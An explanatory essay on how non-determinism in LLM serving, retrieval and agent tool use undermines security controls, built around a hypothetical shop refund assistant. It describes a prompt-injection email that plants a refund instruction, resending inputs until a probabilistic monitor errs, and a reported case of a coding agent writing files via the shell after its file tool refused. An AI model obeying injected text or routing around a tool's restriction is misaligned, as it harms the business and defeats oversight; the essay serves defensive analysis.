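# Non-determinism in AI systems as a source of security failure, and how to locate it in an architecture

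## What non-determinism is, and what security reasoning assumes

A computer component is deterministic when the same inputs always lead to the same output. A pocket calculator is deterministic, and so is most of the code behind a bank's ledger. Applications that use large language models, the programs that generate text for chatbots and automated assistants, contain parts that are not deterministic, so a user can send the same request twice and get two different answers. This variation is harmless and often welcome in a chatbot that drafts birthday messages. It becomes a security problem when the application can spend money, delete files or send messages, because engineers judge such a system's safety largely by how it behaved in testing.

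Non-determinism may cause a control that worked in testing to fail in production, even though nobody changed the software, its settings or the request. This differs from prompt injection, a better-known weakness in which an attacker's text manipulates a language model into doing what the attacker wants. The two often occur in the same system, and each makes the other worse.

### The parts of an AI application

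For example, an online shop might have a support assistant that reads customer emails, retrieves the order records, answers, and can issue refunds. A refund is a consequential action, meaning one with effects outside the system that matter and may be hard to reverse.

Several components handle each email. Orchestrating code, an ordinary program that engineers often call the harness, receives the message and assembles the model's input from the shop's standing instructions, the customer's email, and any background the case needs. Retrieval supplies the background by searching the order database and the shop's help pages. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training fixed before the shop began using it. Given a piece of text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues,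 2026) describes a language model in isolation as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, with no side effects and no lasting state.

The sampler picks one token from the distribution and appends it to the text, and the computation starts again. Its main setting, the temperature, controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Serving software runs the model and the sampler, and groups requests from many users to keep the expensive hardware busy.

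Tools are functions such as "look up order", "send email" and "issue refund". The model can only produce text, so it requests a tool by writing in a format that the orchestrating code recognises. The code then calls the tool and adds the result to the text for the next round. A cautious shop might add a guard model, a second model that classifies emails, replies or proposed refunds as allowed or not. A log stores the inputs and outputs. A run is one pass through this system, from the arriving email to the final reply.

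### Recorded and hidden inputs

Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism belongs to an engineer's description of a system and never to the physical system, and that it depends on what the engineer counts as input and as behaviour. In a talk on the same theme Lee gave a one-line definition: the initial state and the inputs define exactly one behaviour. For security work a practical choice is to count as input whatever someone has recorded. A component is then deterministic if its output is a function of its recorded inputs:

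output = f(recorded inputs)

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a step of conventional software in much the same form, with the next state as a function of the present state and the input, and point out that the assumption does not carry over to language models. For those, the formula needs a second argument:

output = f(recorded inputs, hidden inputs)

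A hidden input is anything that affects the output but that nobody has fixed or recorded. One example is the random seed, the starting number from which the sampler derives its draws. Another is other people's traffic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a server may process one user's prompt together with other users' requests, and how the size of that group can change the answer. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, adds unannounced model updates by the provider. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the effect of the seed but not of the other hidden inputs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that the outputs of commercial model services still vary at that setting.

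In both formulas f is an ordinary function, and they differ in how complete the record is. Dongol's machine-checked proofs in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) rely on this by treating the model's randomness as a seed, so that everything is deterministic once the seed is fixed. A neural network's weights are static, and variation enters through the sampler and the serving software. *AI Invariants Part 1* (Chris and Rich, 2026), a guide for security teams, acknowledges that the weights are static but wrongly places the variation in the networks, which it calls non-deterministic by design. The source matters to anyone who wants to remove the variation, because an operator can fix a seed without changing the network.

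Recording a hidden input helps an investigator replay a past run, but predicting a future run requires fixing the input beforehand. If the shop records each seed, an investigator has one of the things needed to replay Tuesday's run on Wednesday. The record doesn't help predict Thursday's run, which will have a new seed.

Whether a system is deterministic also depends on which outputs count as the same. Mandl and colleagues treat two results as equivalent when they agree on the properties that later steps use, even if they differ otherwise. At the shop, those properties would be whether a refund went out, for how much, and to whom. Ten differently worded emails that all decline a refund then count as one result, while two nearly identical runs that pay £18 and £180 count as different results. An assistant can therefore vary its wording on every run and still be deterministic in the respect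 a security team cares about.

### Four properties that people run together

People who call language models unpredictable may mean any of four things, and only one of them is non-determinism.

In the strict sense, a system is non-deterministic if the same recorded inputs can produce different outputs on different runs. Anyone can look for this by sending the system the same email several times and comparing the outputs.

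Sensitivity to small changes in input is not the same as non-determinism, and fully deterministic systems can have it. For example, an assistant may treat two customers differently because one wrote "money back" and the other wrote "refund". *The Three-Ring Architecture* (Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández, 2026) illustrates the difference with a butterfly and dice. The butterfly is in a deterministic system, where its small movements may have huge effects that an investigator could in principle trace back, while the dice introduce real variation. The paper also claims that nobody can trace a bad throw of the dice to its origin. That seems too strong, because anyone who has recorded all the hidden inputs can replay the throw. The claim holds only while those inputs stay hidden.

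Opacity means that nobody can predict a model's output for a new email by reading its weights. Even if the model gave the same output every time for that email, the reason for it would be no easier to find.

The last property is that the input language is open-ended. A payment form takes an order number and an amount, so a programmer can define what is valid and reject everything else. The support assistant takes any text, and no one can test every possible email.

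If the shop fixed the seed and ran the model on a server that computed each request the same way regardless of other traffic, variation between runs would disappear. The assistant would still be sensitive, opaque and open to any wording. An attacker would still search for an email that worked, and could then reuse it with the same result every time. This repeatability would also make the attack easier to reproduce in the laboratory.

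*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the trusted computing base of agents, systems in which a model calls tools in a loop, has become probabilistic. The trusted computing base is all the parts that must work correctly for a security policy to hold. The paper draws three consequences: a monitor that is right 99% of the time leaves 1% to exploit, nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, and attackers can search for harmless-looking inputs that cause violations. The last two problems would remain even if the model were perfectly repeatable.

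The 99% figure can mean two things. The monitor may always misjudge the same 1% of emails, in which case the attacker has to find one of them. Or it may have a 1% chance of misjudging any given email each time it checks. Non-determinism causes the failure only in this second case, where the attacker can resend the same email until the monitor misjudges it.

### What security engineers take for granted

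Security engineers start from a policy that states who may do what. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, illustrated one as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Developers of ordinary applications can usually write such a policy in advance, but this is harder for agents. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 of a software project. The right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box, but nobody could have known this before the request arrived. The shop's policy is easier to write because the shop can decide in advance when a refund is due.

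Something then has to enforce the policy on every request. Anderson's report uses the term reference monitor for the idea that a system checks every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the mechanism can also defeat it.
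- The system must always invoke it. Any code that runs with the check suspended becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

The report applied these to a machine of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

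The third assumption is that a program that has been tested and found correct will be correct next time. Anderson's report says that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a system and fails, the system's security is still unknown, since the team may have missed a flaw. This concern is about requests the team never tried. For those it did try, the panel assumed that a program that refused a request on Monday would refuse the same request, in the same state, on Tuesday. Repeatability is not among the three requirements, presumably because the panel saw no reason to ask for it. The report comes closest to such a requirement when it assumes that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults.

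A language model acting as a reference monitor can meet one of the requirements, which is to be invoked on every request. Ordinary code can do the invoking, but it must cover every path, which is harder than it sounds. Li and colleagues tested Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, whose file tool refuses to write outside the user's working folder. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the command shell to write a file outside that folder. In four of those runs, the file tool had first refused.

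A current language model cannot meet the size requirement. Anderson's panel thought 300,000 instructions were too many, and a current model has billions of weights and accepts free text. Testing a deterministic system at least settles the cases tested, but when a model is non-deterministic, a passed test gives only an estimate of how the same test will go next time.

A model is also not tamper-proof when it reads text from the party it is supposed to control, because an attacker can manipulate it through the wording of that text without changing the weights. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written into a model's instructions fail all three of Anderson's requirements, because the model may not follow them, injected text can override them, and nobody can verify their effect. They extend this concern to separate models that act as monitors, but they rely on argument there and did not try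 to construct a request that would fool one.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare the problem to building memory protection on a no-execute bit that works only with some probability. A no-execute bit is a hardware feature that stops a processor from running data as if it were program code. They suspect that provable defences on such a base may be impossible. Chris and Rich conclude that a non-deterministic process cannot be a control point, and they put their controls in the harness. They don't despair, because people are non-deterministic too and companies manage to set firm limits around them. Putting controls in the harness is sound advice, but non-determinism is only part of the reason, because a perfectly repeatable model would still be neither tamper-proof nor small enough to verify.

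### Prompt injection, and one email on two days

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. This works because the model receives the user's request and the outside material as one body of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

An agent can be right to follow instructions it finds during a task. For example, an agent summarising a software issue may read that the issue depends on another one, and sensibly summarise both. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish this from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

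Suppose a fraudster emails the shop about a late parcel and adds a line telling the support system that the order qualifies for an immediate full refund. On Monday the orchestrating code gives the model the shop's instructions, the email and the order record. The model then computes probabilities for the first token of its output, giving (in invented figures) 97% to tokens that open a polite reply and 3% to a token that opens a refund request. The sampler picks from the 97%, the fraudster gets an apology, and the security team notes that the attack failed. On Tuesday the same email arrives and the order record has not changed, so the log shows the same inputs as on Monday. The probabilities are also the same, but the sampler has a new seed and this time picks the 3% token. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the model goes on to write a complete refund request, which the orchestrating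 code passes to the payment tool. Greedy decoding would not rule this out. If the two openings were almost equally probable, a different load on the server could change the arithmetic enough to swap their order.

The injected line made a refund a possible output, and the hidden inputs determined which day it happened. Without the variation, the email would have had the same result on both days, and the security team would have learned that result from Monday's test.

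One response to non-determinism is to assume the worst case. In Dongol's threat model, the attacker chooses which text the model treats as an instruction and when the model obeys it. A proof that covers every such choice also covers the runs in which the model obeys by chance, provided the model's random choices do not depend on the user's secrets or the monitor's responses. However, the proofs apply only to agents whose plan is fixed by a trusted component before any outside text comes in, and they address only data leaks. They do not cover a support assistant that chooses its next tool after reading the email and whose worst mistake is to pay out money.

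## Why a model server gives different answers to the same request

Fixing the seed, or setting the temperature to 0, would remove the random sampling that gave the fraudster an apology on Monday and a refund on Tuesday. The remaining variation comes from rounding in the server's arithmetic, and the rounding depends on how many other requests the server is handling at the time.

### From scores to a token

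At each step the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software divides each score by the temperature and turns the results into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give it in this form:

P(token i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

Here yᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1.

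Suppose only two tokens have a real chance, "refuse" and "comply", and "refuse" scores 4 points higher. The formula then reduces to P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(4/T)). At temperature 1 the sampler picks "comply" 1.8% of the time. At 0.5 this falls to 0.03%, and at 2 it rises to 11.9%. The model's scores are the same in all three cases, so temperature, a setting outside the model, changes the chance of compliance by a factor of more than 300.

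A fixed seed makes the sampler's random draws repeatable, but a request on a shared server may not receive the same draws each time. Requests in a batch occupy numbered slots. If the software ties its random numbers to the slots, a request that lands in a different slot gets different numbers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by tying the random number generator to the request. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) uses a sampling function from SGLang, an open-source serving program. The function calculates its random noise deterministically from the seed, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

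### Why temperature 0 does not end the variation

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the top-scoring token. Many people have assumed this makes a model's output repeatable.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee identical answers. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, found that ChatGPT's programs were more consistent at temperature 0 than at the default of 1, but some still varied. They called the reason controversial and listed several hypotheses. Atil and colleagues later tested models on multiple-choice questions and, according to Zhao and colleagues, found variation in every hosted model, with gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst possible scores across repeated runs.

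Computers store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed count of significant digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

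A model's scores are computed from many such sums, and the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which contain many small processors working in parallel. Programs called kernels divide the work among them. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request. If the batch holds one request, the kernel gives half the numbers to each of two processors so that neither is idle, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch holds four requests, the kernel can keep the processors busy by giving each one whole requests, and it computes ((a + b) + c) + d. The two sums are equal in ordinary arithmetic, but rounding can make their computed results differ.

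The batch size in turn depends on the server's load. Serving programs admit new requests and drop finished ones between tokens, so the batch may change size many times during a single answer. Most of the fast kernels in ordinary use are not batch-invariant, which means that a request's result can depend on which other requests are in the batch or how many there are.

Thinking Machines Lab disputes an older explanation, which attributes the differences to concurrent threads. The processors in a GPU finish their work in an unpredictable order, so if each one added its part to a shared total as it finished, the order of addition would differ from run to run. The lab argues that this does not happen when a model answers a request, because the computation typically doesn't use the operation required, an atomic add. Gond and colleagues agree that it is typically absent. The lab's engineers ran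 the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits each time. They then ran the multiplication on one row of numbers alone and on the same row in a batch of 2,048. The two results for that row differed, but the difference was the same when they reran the script.

According to this explanation, a server that received the same requests in the same batches would return the same answers, and users see variation only because other users' traffic changes.

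Thinking Machines Lab illustrates the thread explanation with a passage from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), but the paper's measurements fit the newer account as well. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU, and each of these can change the order of addition without any race between threads.

Thinking Machines Lab also measured the effect on whole answers. It sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, generating 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

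### How often a token changes

Rounding shifts the scores only slightly, so at temperature 0 it changes the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied. In one such case from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that token on. At higher temperatures with a fixed seed, rounding can also change the token when the random draw falls very near the boundary between two tokens.

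Chu, Zhou and Zhang measured how often this happens (*MarginGate*, 2026). They ran five open models on mathematics and programming problems at temperature 0, once with batch-invariant kernels as a reference and then with ordinary kernels at various batch sizes. They counted only the steps up to the first disagreement, since texts that have already diverged can be expected to have different next tokens. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of these steps produced a different token.

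Those small percentages compound over a long answer. If each step has a 0.5% chance of changing and the steps are independent, a 500-token answer has about an 8% chance (0.995⁵⁰⁰) of staying the same. At the low and high ends of the measured range, that chance would be 22% and about 0.1%.

The independence assumption can be checked against a later experiment. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) had a small model answer 256 arithmetic word problems and compared single requests with batches of 32. They counted 197 changed tokens in about 30,000, a rate of 0.65%. Answers averaged 119 tokens, so if each token changed independently at that rate, 54% of answers would change. The measured share was 53.8%. The experiment covers only one small model and one kind of problem, but the simple arithmetic seems to give the right order of magnitude.

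The same arithmetic would overstate the variation between two runs picked at random from a real server, because both may have been processed in batches of the same size. Different batch sizes can also lead to the same order of addition. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty got identical statistics for batches of 16, 32 and 64, and concluded that rounding follows a small set of paths rather than behaving like random noise.

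Researchers disagree somewhat about why long answers diverge more. Yuan and colleagues describe small errors that build up as the model writes. Chu and colleagues looked for such a build-up in the intermediate results that a server stores for each token, and did not find one. The error stayed low and steady until a token changed, then jumped by a factor of at least 12. If they are right, a long answer is less repeatable mainly because it has more near-ties, and until a token changes, the error is about as likely to alter the 400th token as the 4th.

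A single changed token can change everything after it. Gond and colleagues ran requests alone and then again under a realistic load. The two answers usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most had almost no matching stretch after it. The difference may be harmless, as with Feynman's birthplace, but whether the model refuses a request can change in the same way.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such changes affect correctness. They ran four models at temperature 0 under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Results varied most for a small reasoning model (one that writes out long working before its answer) on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Across the 12 configurations, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, and its output length typically varied by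 about 9,000 tokens. With only 30 problems, each is worth 3.3 points, which exaggerates the swings in accuracy. The accuracy of the two models without long working varied by less than 2 points on the same problems.

### Number formats, hardware and model design

The size of the rounding error depends on the number format. Most servers use 16-bit formats to save memory and time. The common BF16 format stores 7 binary digits of precision, FP16 stores 10, and the 32-bit FP32 stores 23. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the smallest disturbance to the gap between the top two scores was exactly 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, as expected with three fewer binary digits. In 32,640 steps of one model, batching changed 320 tokens in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. Yuan and colleagues saw over 90% of one model's answers diverge in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32, so FP32 nearly removes the variation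 but does not guarantee identical answers.

Hardware also affects how much answers vary. Yuan and colleagues found somewhat more variation with four GPUs than with two, probably because the work can be divided in more ways, and slightly more on one type of GPU than on another. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that batch-invariant kernels eliminate variation within one device but still depend on its architecture. A provider that runs the same request on different types of GPU may therefore return different answers, even if each machine's results are perfectly repeatable.

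Variation can also disappear by coincidence at certain sequence lengths or on certain hardware. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty gave a small model sequences of 512 tokens, batching did not change the scores. At 256 tokens, it changed them at more than half of the steps. They also found that an operation whose results varied on Nvidia hardware gave bit-identical results on an Apple machine. An engineer who happened to test at 512 tokens could conclude that the server was deterministic and be wrong about most of its traffic.

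Expert routing is a more doubtful source. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If each expert accepts a limited number of tokens per batch, one user's tokens might push another's to a different expert. Ouyang and colleagues suggested this as one possible cause of ChatGPT's varying answers but didn't test it. Thinking Machines Lab got identical answers from Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, by replacing only the kernels, so expert routing needn't cause variation. A commercial provider with a different routing scheme could still have the problem.

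In speculative decoding, a process that uses less compute drafts several tokens and the full model then checks them together, which speeds up generation. Checking them together changes the shape of the computation, so it could plausibly change the rounding too. Chu and colleagues did not test speculative decoding, but they warn that a changed token may have further effects there by altering which drafts the server accepts.

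### Making a server repeatable, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to process every request alone. This works, but it gives up the batching that makes large models affordable to run. Another is to compute in FP32, which Yuan and colleagues say doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. They propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps diverging answers below 3.4%. But when Chu and colleagues timed it on an 8-billion-parameter model, it took about four and a half times as long as ordinary BF16.

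#### Batch-invariant kernels

Batch-invariant kernels remove the cause by adding numbers in the same order at every batch size, but they can no longer choose the fastest way to divide the work. In the four-number example, the kernel would have to split every sum in two even when there were enough requests to keep all the processors busy.

Estimates of this slowdown vary widely. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24% to 36% in tokens per second when they turned on SGLang's deterministic mode for large offline jobs. Zhao and colleagues report losses of up to 74% with vLLM, another open-source serving program, on much larger models. The figures come from different models, machines and kernel versions, so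 none of them applies generally.

Making answers repeatable also slows requests from people who did not ask for it, because all the requests in a batch go through the same kernels. Gond and colleagues had a server handle 11 requests at once. When one of them needed a deterministic answer, output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

#### Checking and repairing tokens

Gond and colleagues built LLM-42 to limit the extra computation to requests that need repeatable output. The server generates tokens the usual fast way but doesn't send them to the user immediately. After a fixed number of tokens, say 64, it recomputes them in one pass that always has the same shape, so the additions always happen in the same order. The server releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it keeps the recomputed token, discards everything after it and resumes from there. It also replaces the stored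 intermediate results with those from the repeatable pass, since a rounding difference left in them could affect later tokens.

This is practical because checking many known tokens together is much faster than generating them one at a time, and because disagreements are rare. In the test with one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% less than the ordinary server. When every request had to be deterministic, it was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads. In the worst workload, the server recomputed about 11% of its tokens.

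MarginGate, Chu and colleagues' system, reduces the checking further by comparing the top two scores at each step and recomputing the step only if the gap between them is below a threshold. On Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, 18.6% of steps fell below the threshold. With 8 requests in a batch, MarginGate added 29% to the running time, while LLM-42 added 65%. The advantage shrank with bigger batches, and at 64 requests MarginGate added 74% and LLM-42 added 107%.

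MarginGate's weak point is the threshold. In theory, a gap of twice the largest rounding disturbance is safe, because the leading score may fall by the size of that disturbance while the runner-up rises by the same amount. For Llama-3.1-8B, the largest disturbance that Chu and colleagues measured in calibration implied a threshold of about 1.8. Yet 1.7% of answers still varied at a threshold of 2, and the variation disappeared only at 4, so the calibration had evidently missed some larger disturbances. Test prompts can support a threshold chosen this way, but they can't prove that it is safe for other prompts, including those an attacker picks. One reasoning model had so many near-ties that MarginGate had to check half the steps. Its overhead then exceeded LLM-42's, although part of it came from the prototype restarting generation after each repair.

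#### Keeping the batch the same size

The *CoRun* system of Zhao and colleagues keeps the ordinary fast kernels but controls the batches they receive. Most of these kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in the batch, if the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt alone and generates tokens in batches of 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. It also turns off one optimisation in the model's attention layers and combines results from several GPUs in a fixed order.

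In tests on three very large models, including DeepSeek-V3, CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. It suits a busy server, but with only one active request and more than 64 places to fill, it was slower than those kernels because almost all the work went into dummy tokens.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a request's answer does not depend on the other requests, its place in the batch or the order of arrival, assuming the same hardware, kernel versions, number format and number of GPUs. Their practical test used only 32 prompts per model and at most 8 tokens per answer. An ordinary server that changes 0.5% of tokens should alter only one or two in a test this small, so matching tokens alone would be weak evidence. However, they also required the probability of every chosen token to match exactly, a much stricter check, and every prompt passed.

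#### Training the model to be more decisive

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the number of near-ties by adding a penalty during fine-tuning (extra training) whenever the gap between the top two scores was too small. They set the required gap at twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured rounding disturbance. Compared with the same training without the penalty, this cut the number of changed tokens by 35% and the share of diverging answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. A smaller required gap lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, but removed only about a tenth of the changes.

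The remaining near-ties could still flip at gaps as wide as before, because training does not change the hardware's rounding. The benefit also disappeared on programming problems, which the fine-tuning had not covered. This kind of fine-tuning lowers the rate of variation but cannot guarantee consistent answers, and the reported tests so far cover only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer.

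### What a customer of a hosted model can fix

An organisation that runs an open model on its own machines can use most of these remedies. LMSYS has built batch-invariant kernels into SGLang, and vLLM has a similar mode. The operator can also keep the hardware, software versions and number format constant.

A customer who reaches a model through a provider's service can fix only the text of the request and sometimes the temperature and the seed. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. In the paper's three runs of the same task, GPT-5's overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A stable average can hide variation in individual results, which matter to a shop that pays refunds.

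The provider controls the batch size, the kernels, the type and number of GPUs and the number format. Providers have been fairly open about the resulting variation. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Google's documentation described its models' output at temperature 0 as mostly deterministic, OpenAI's recommended setting a seed to reduce variation further, and Anthropic's advised customers to sample several times and compare the answers.

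Customers can measure how much the answers vary. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent each prompt 10 times at temperature 0 to two of Anthropic's models. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The variation also depended on the prompt, so a shop would need to run a similar test with its own emails, and the result would describe the provider's servers only as they were that day.

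A customer can also store answers and reuse them. *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025) mentions this as one way to make a program deterministic when it calls a closed model. If the shop saved the assistant's output for Monday's email, it could reuse that output for an identical email on Tuesday without calling the model again, as long as the order record and everything else in the model's input were also identical. If a fraudster changed one word, the provider's server would compute a new answer in whatever batch it was running at the time.

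## Variation outside the model: retrieval, tools and chains of steps

The shop can reuse Monday's answer only if the input matches, and much of that input comes from outside the model. The shop's assistant reads help pages found by a search, an order record from a database, and perhaps a courier's tracking page. If any of these has changed, even a perfectly repeatable server will compute its answer from different text.

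All of these are hidden inputs unless the log stores the full text that the model received. If it stores only the customer's email, the log shows the same input for both runs, even though their answers differ.

### Search results, live pages and memory

Many retrieval systems turn each document and query into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then look for the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. Comparing the query with every document is slow in a large collection, so many systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only part of the collection and can miss a close match. A frozen index will usually return the same results for the same query. But building an index often involves random choices, so two indexes of the same documents can miss different matches, and adding or deleting a document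 changes the index. The results therefore depend on a hidden input, the exact state of the index that handled the query.

Suppose one help page contains the rule that refunds above £100 need a manager's approval. If the search finds that page on Monday but misses it on Tuesday, the model processes Tuesday's refund request without the rule. Anyone who can add documents to the collection may also be able to push the page out of the results.

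Tools that fetch live web pages or call another company's service return whatever is there at that moment. A security team may test the assistant on a harmless page, and the page's owner may inject an instruction an hour later. The owner could also show one version to the team's scanner and another to the assistant. In either case, a passed test covers only the version the team received.

Some assistants keep notes between conversations, and those notes are an input to every later run, so a rare error can become permanent. If in one run out of fifty the model wrongly notes that a customer is allowed refunds without returning the goods, every later run that reads the note starts from that error. An injected instruction can persist in the same way, long after the assistant has read the email that carried it.

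### Timeouts and retries

Suppose the shop's code asks a payment service to refund £18 and gets no reply within ten seconds. The request may never have arrived, or the service may have paid and the reply got lost. If the code tries again, the customer may receive £36. Payment services commonly prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label on the request that lets the service recognise a repeat and act only once.

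The key works when ordinary code repeats the request exactly. If the code instead reports the timeout to the model, the model may write a new refund request, possibly for a different amount, and the code may attach a new key to it. The payment service would then treat it as a new request. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue more generally that each retry by a model is another sampled decision, so retries can lower the error rate of a step without limiting the errors across a long run.

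A time limit can also expire while the model is working. In one test of agents that operate a web browser, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026, *Atomicity for Agents*) used a login code that expires after a short time. An agent that takes longer than that to plan its next action submits an expired code, gets a new one and may fail again in the same way. This can lead to an endless loop or a locked account, and the website's owner can cause it deliberately by shortening the time limit.

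### Which model handles the request

Customers often request a model by an alias, a general name that the provider can point to a newer version without notice. The shop's log may show the same name before and after the change, even though the shop ran all its security tests on the old version.

Some services also choose a model for each request. A router may send easy questions to a cheap model, and a fallback rule may use a second model when the first is overloaded. The router's choice and the current load are then hidden inputs. An attacker who words an email to look easy to the router, or sends it at a busy time, may reach the model that is worst at resisting injected instructions. Tests on the main model alone would not reveal this weakness.

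### From a changed token to a changed action

A changed token in a chatbot affects the rest of one answer, but in an agent it can also change the next tool call and so the result the agent reads and continues from. The shop's assistant might look up the order in one run and find that the parcel arrived. In another run it might look up the customer first and find a note about an earlier complaint. The model then works from different facts in each run, even if rounding on its server causes no further differences. The sequence of model outputs, tool calls and results in one run is called a trajectory.

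*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) analyses 60,000 trajectories of coding agents. The agents combined three open-weight models with two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at each model's recommended temperature, and every combination ran ten times on 500 software problems. Unit tests checked the solutions. Two runs of the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. For one model, the median position of the first difference was the 5th token at temperature 1 and the 56th at temperature 0. Temperature 0 therefore delayed the divergence but did not prevent it, and the overall success rate varied between runs at least as much as at the recommended temperature.

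In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model worked on the same problem in Django, a web framework. Its first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical, but it continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the problem.

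Different paths often lead to the same result, however. For Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that five runs with the simpler harness all succeed on 49.1% of problems, and that at least one succeeds on 76.2%. All five fail on the remaining 23.8%, so the runs have the same outcome on about 73% of problems. A weaker model with the other harness solved 15.5% of problems every time and 52.9% at least once, so its runs had the same outcome on about 63%. The outcome here is only whether the code passes the unit tests, and two programs can both pass when only one contains a security hole.

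Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, looked at office tasks such as finding a contact and sending an email. Six models did 19 tasks ten times each at temperature 1, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared each pair of runs in two ways:

- Tool order: how few insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one run's list of tools into the other's, scaled so that identical lists score 1. The average was 0.87.
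- Arguments: how many of the values passed to the tools at each step were the same in both runs, as a share of all the values in either. The average was 0.69.

The agents thus mostly used the same tools in the same order but with different arguments. When tool calls differed between runs, the first difference came in the first two steps 60% of the time. The half of tasks with more consistent tool order had a success rate of 90.2%, against 61.2% for the other half. Consistency of arguments had no detectable relation to success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

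That conclusion is too broad for security. Many of the arguments were search phrases and message texts, where different wording does no harm. But a payee or an amount is also an argument, and one wrong value there can cause the entire loss. Yagubyan also suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run to catch most of the variation. This might help with reliability, but it would miss an attack in a document that the agent opens at the third step.

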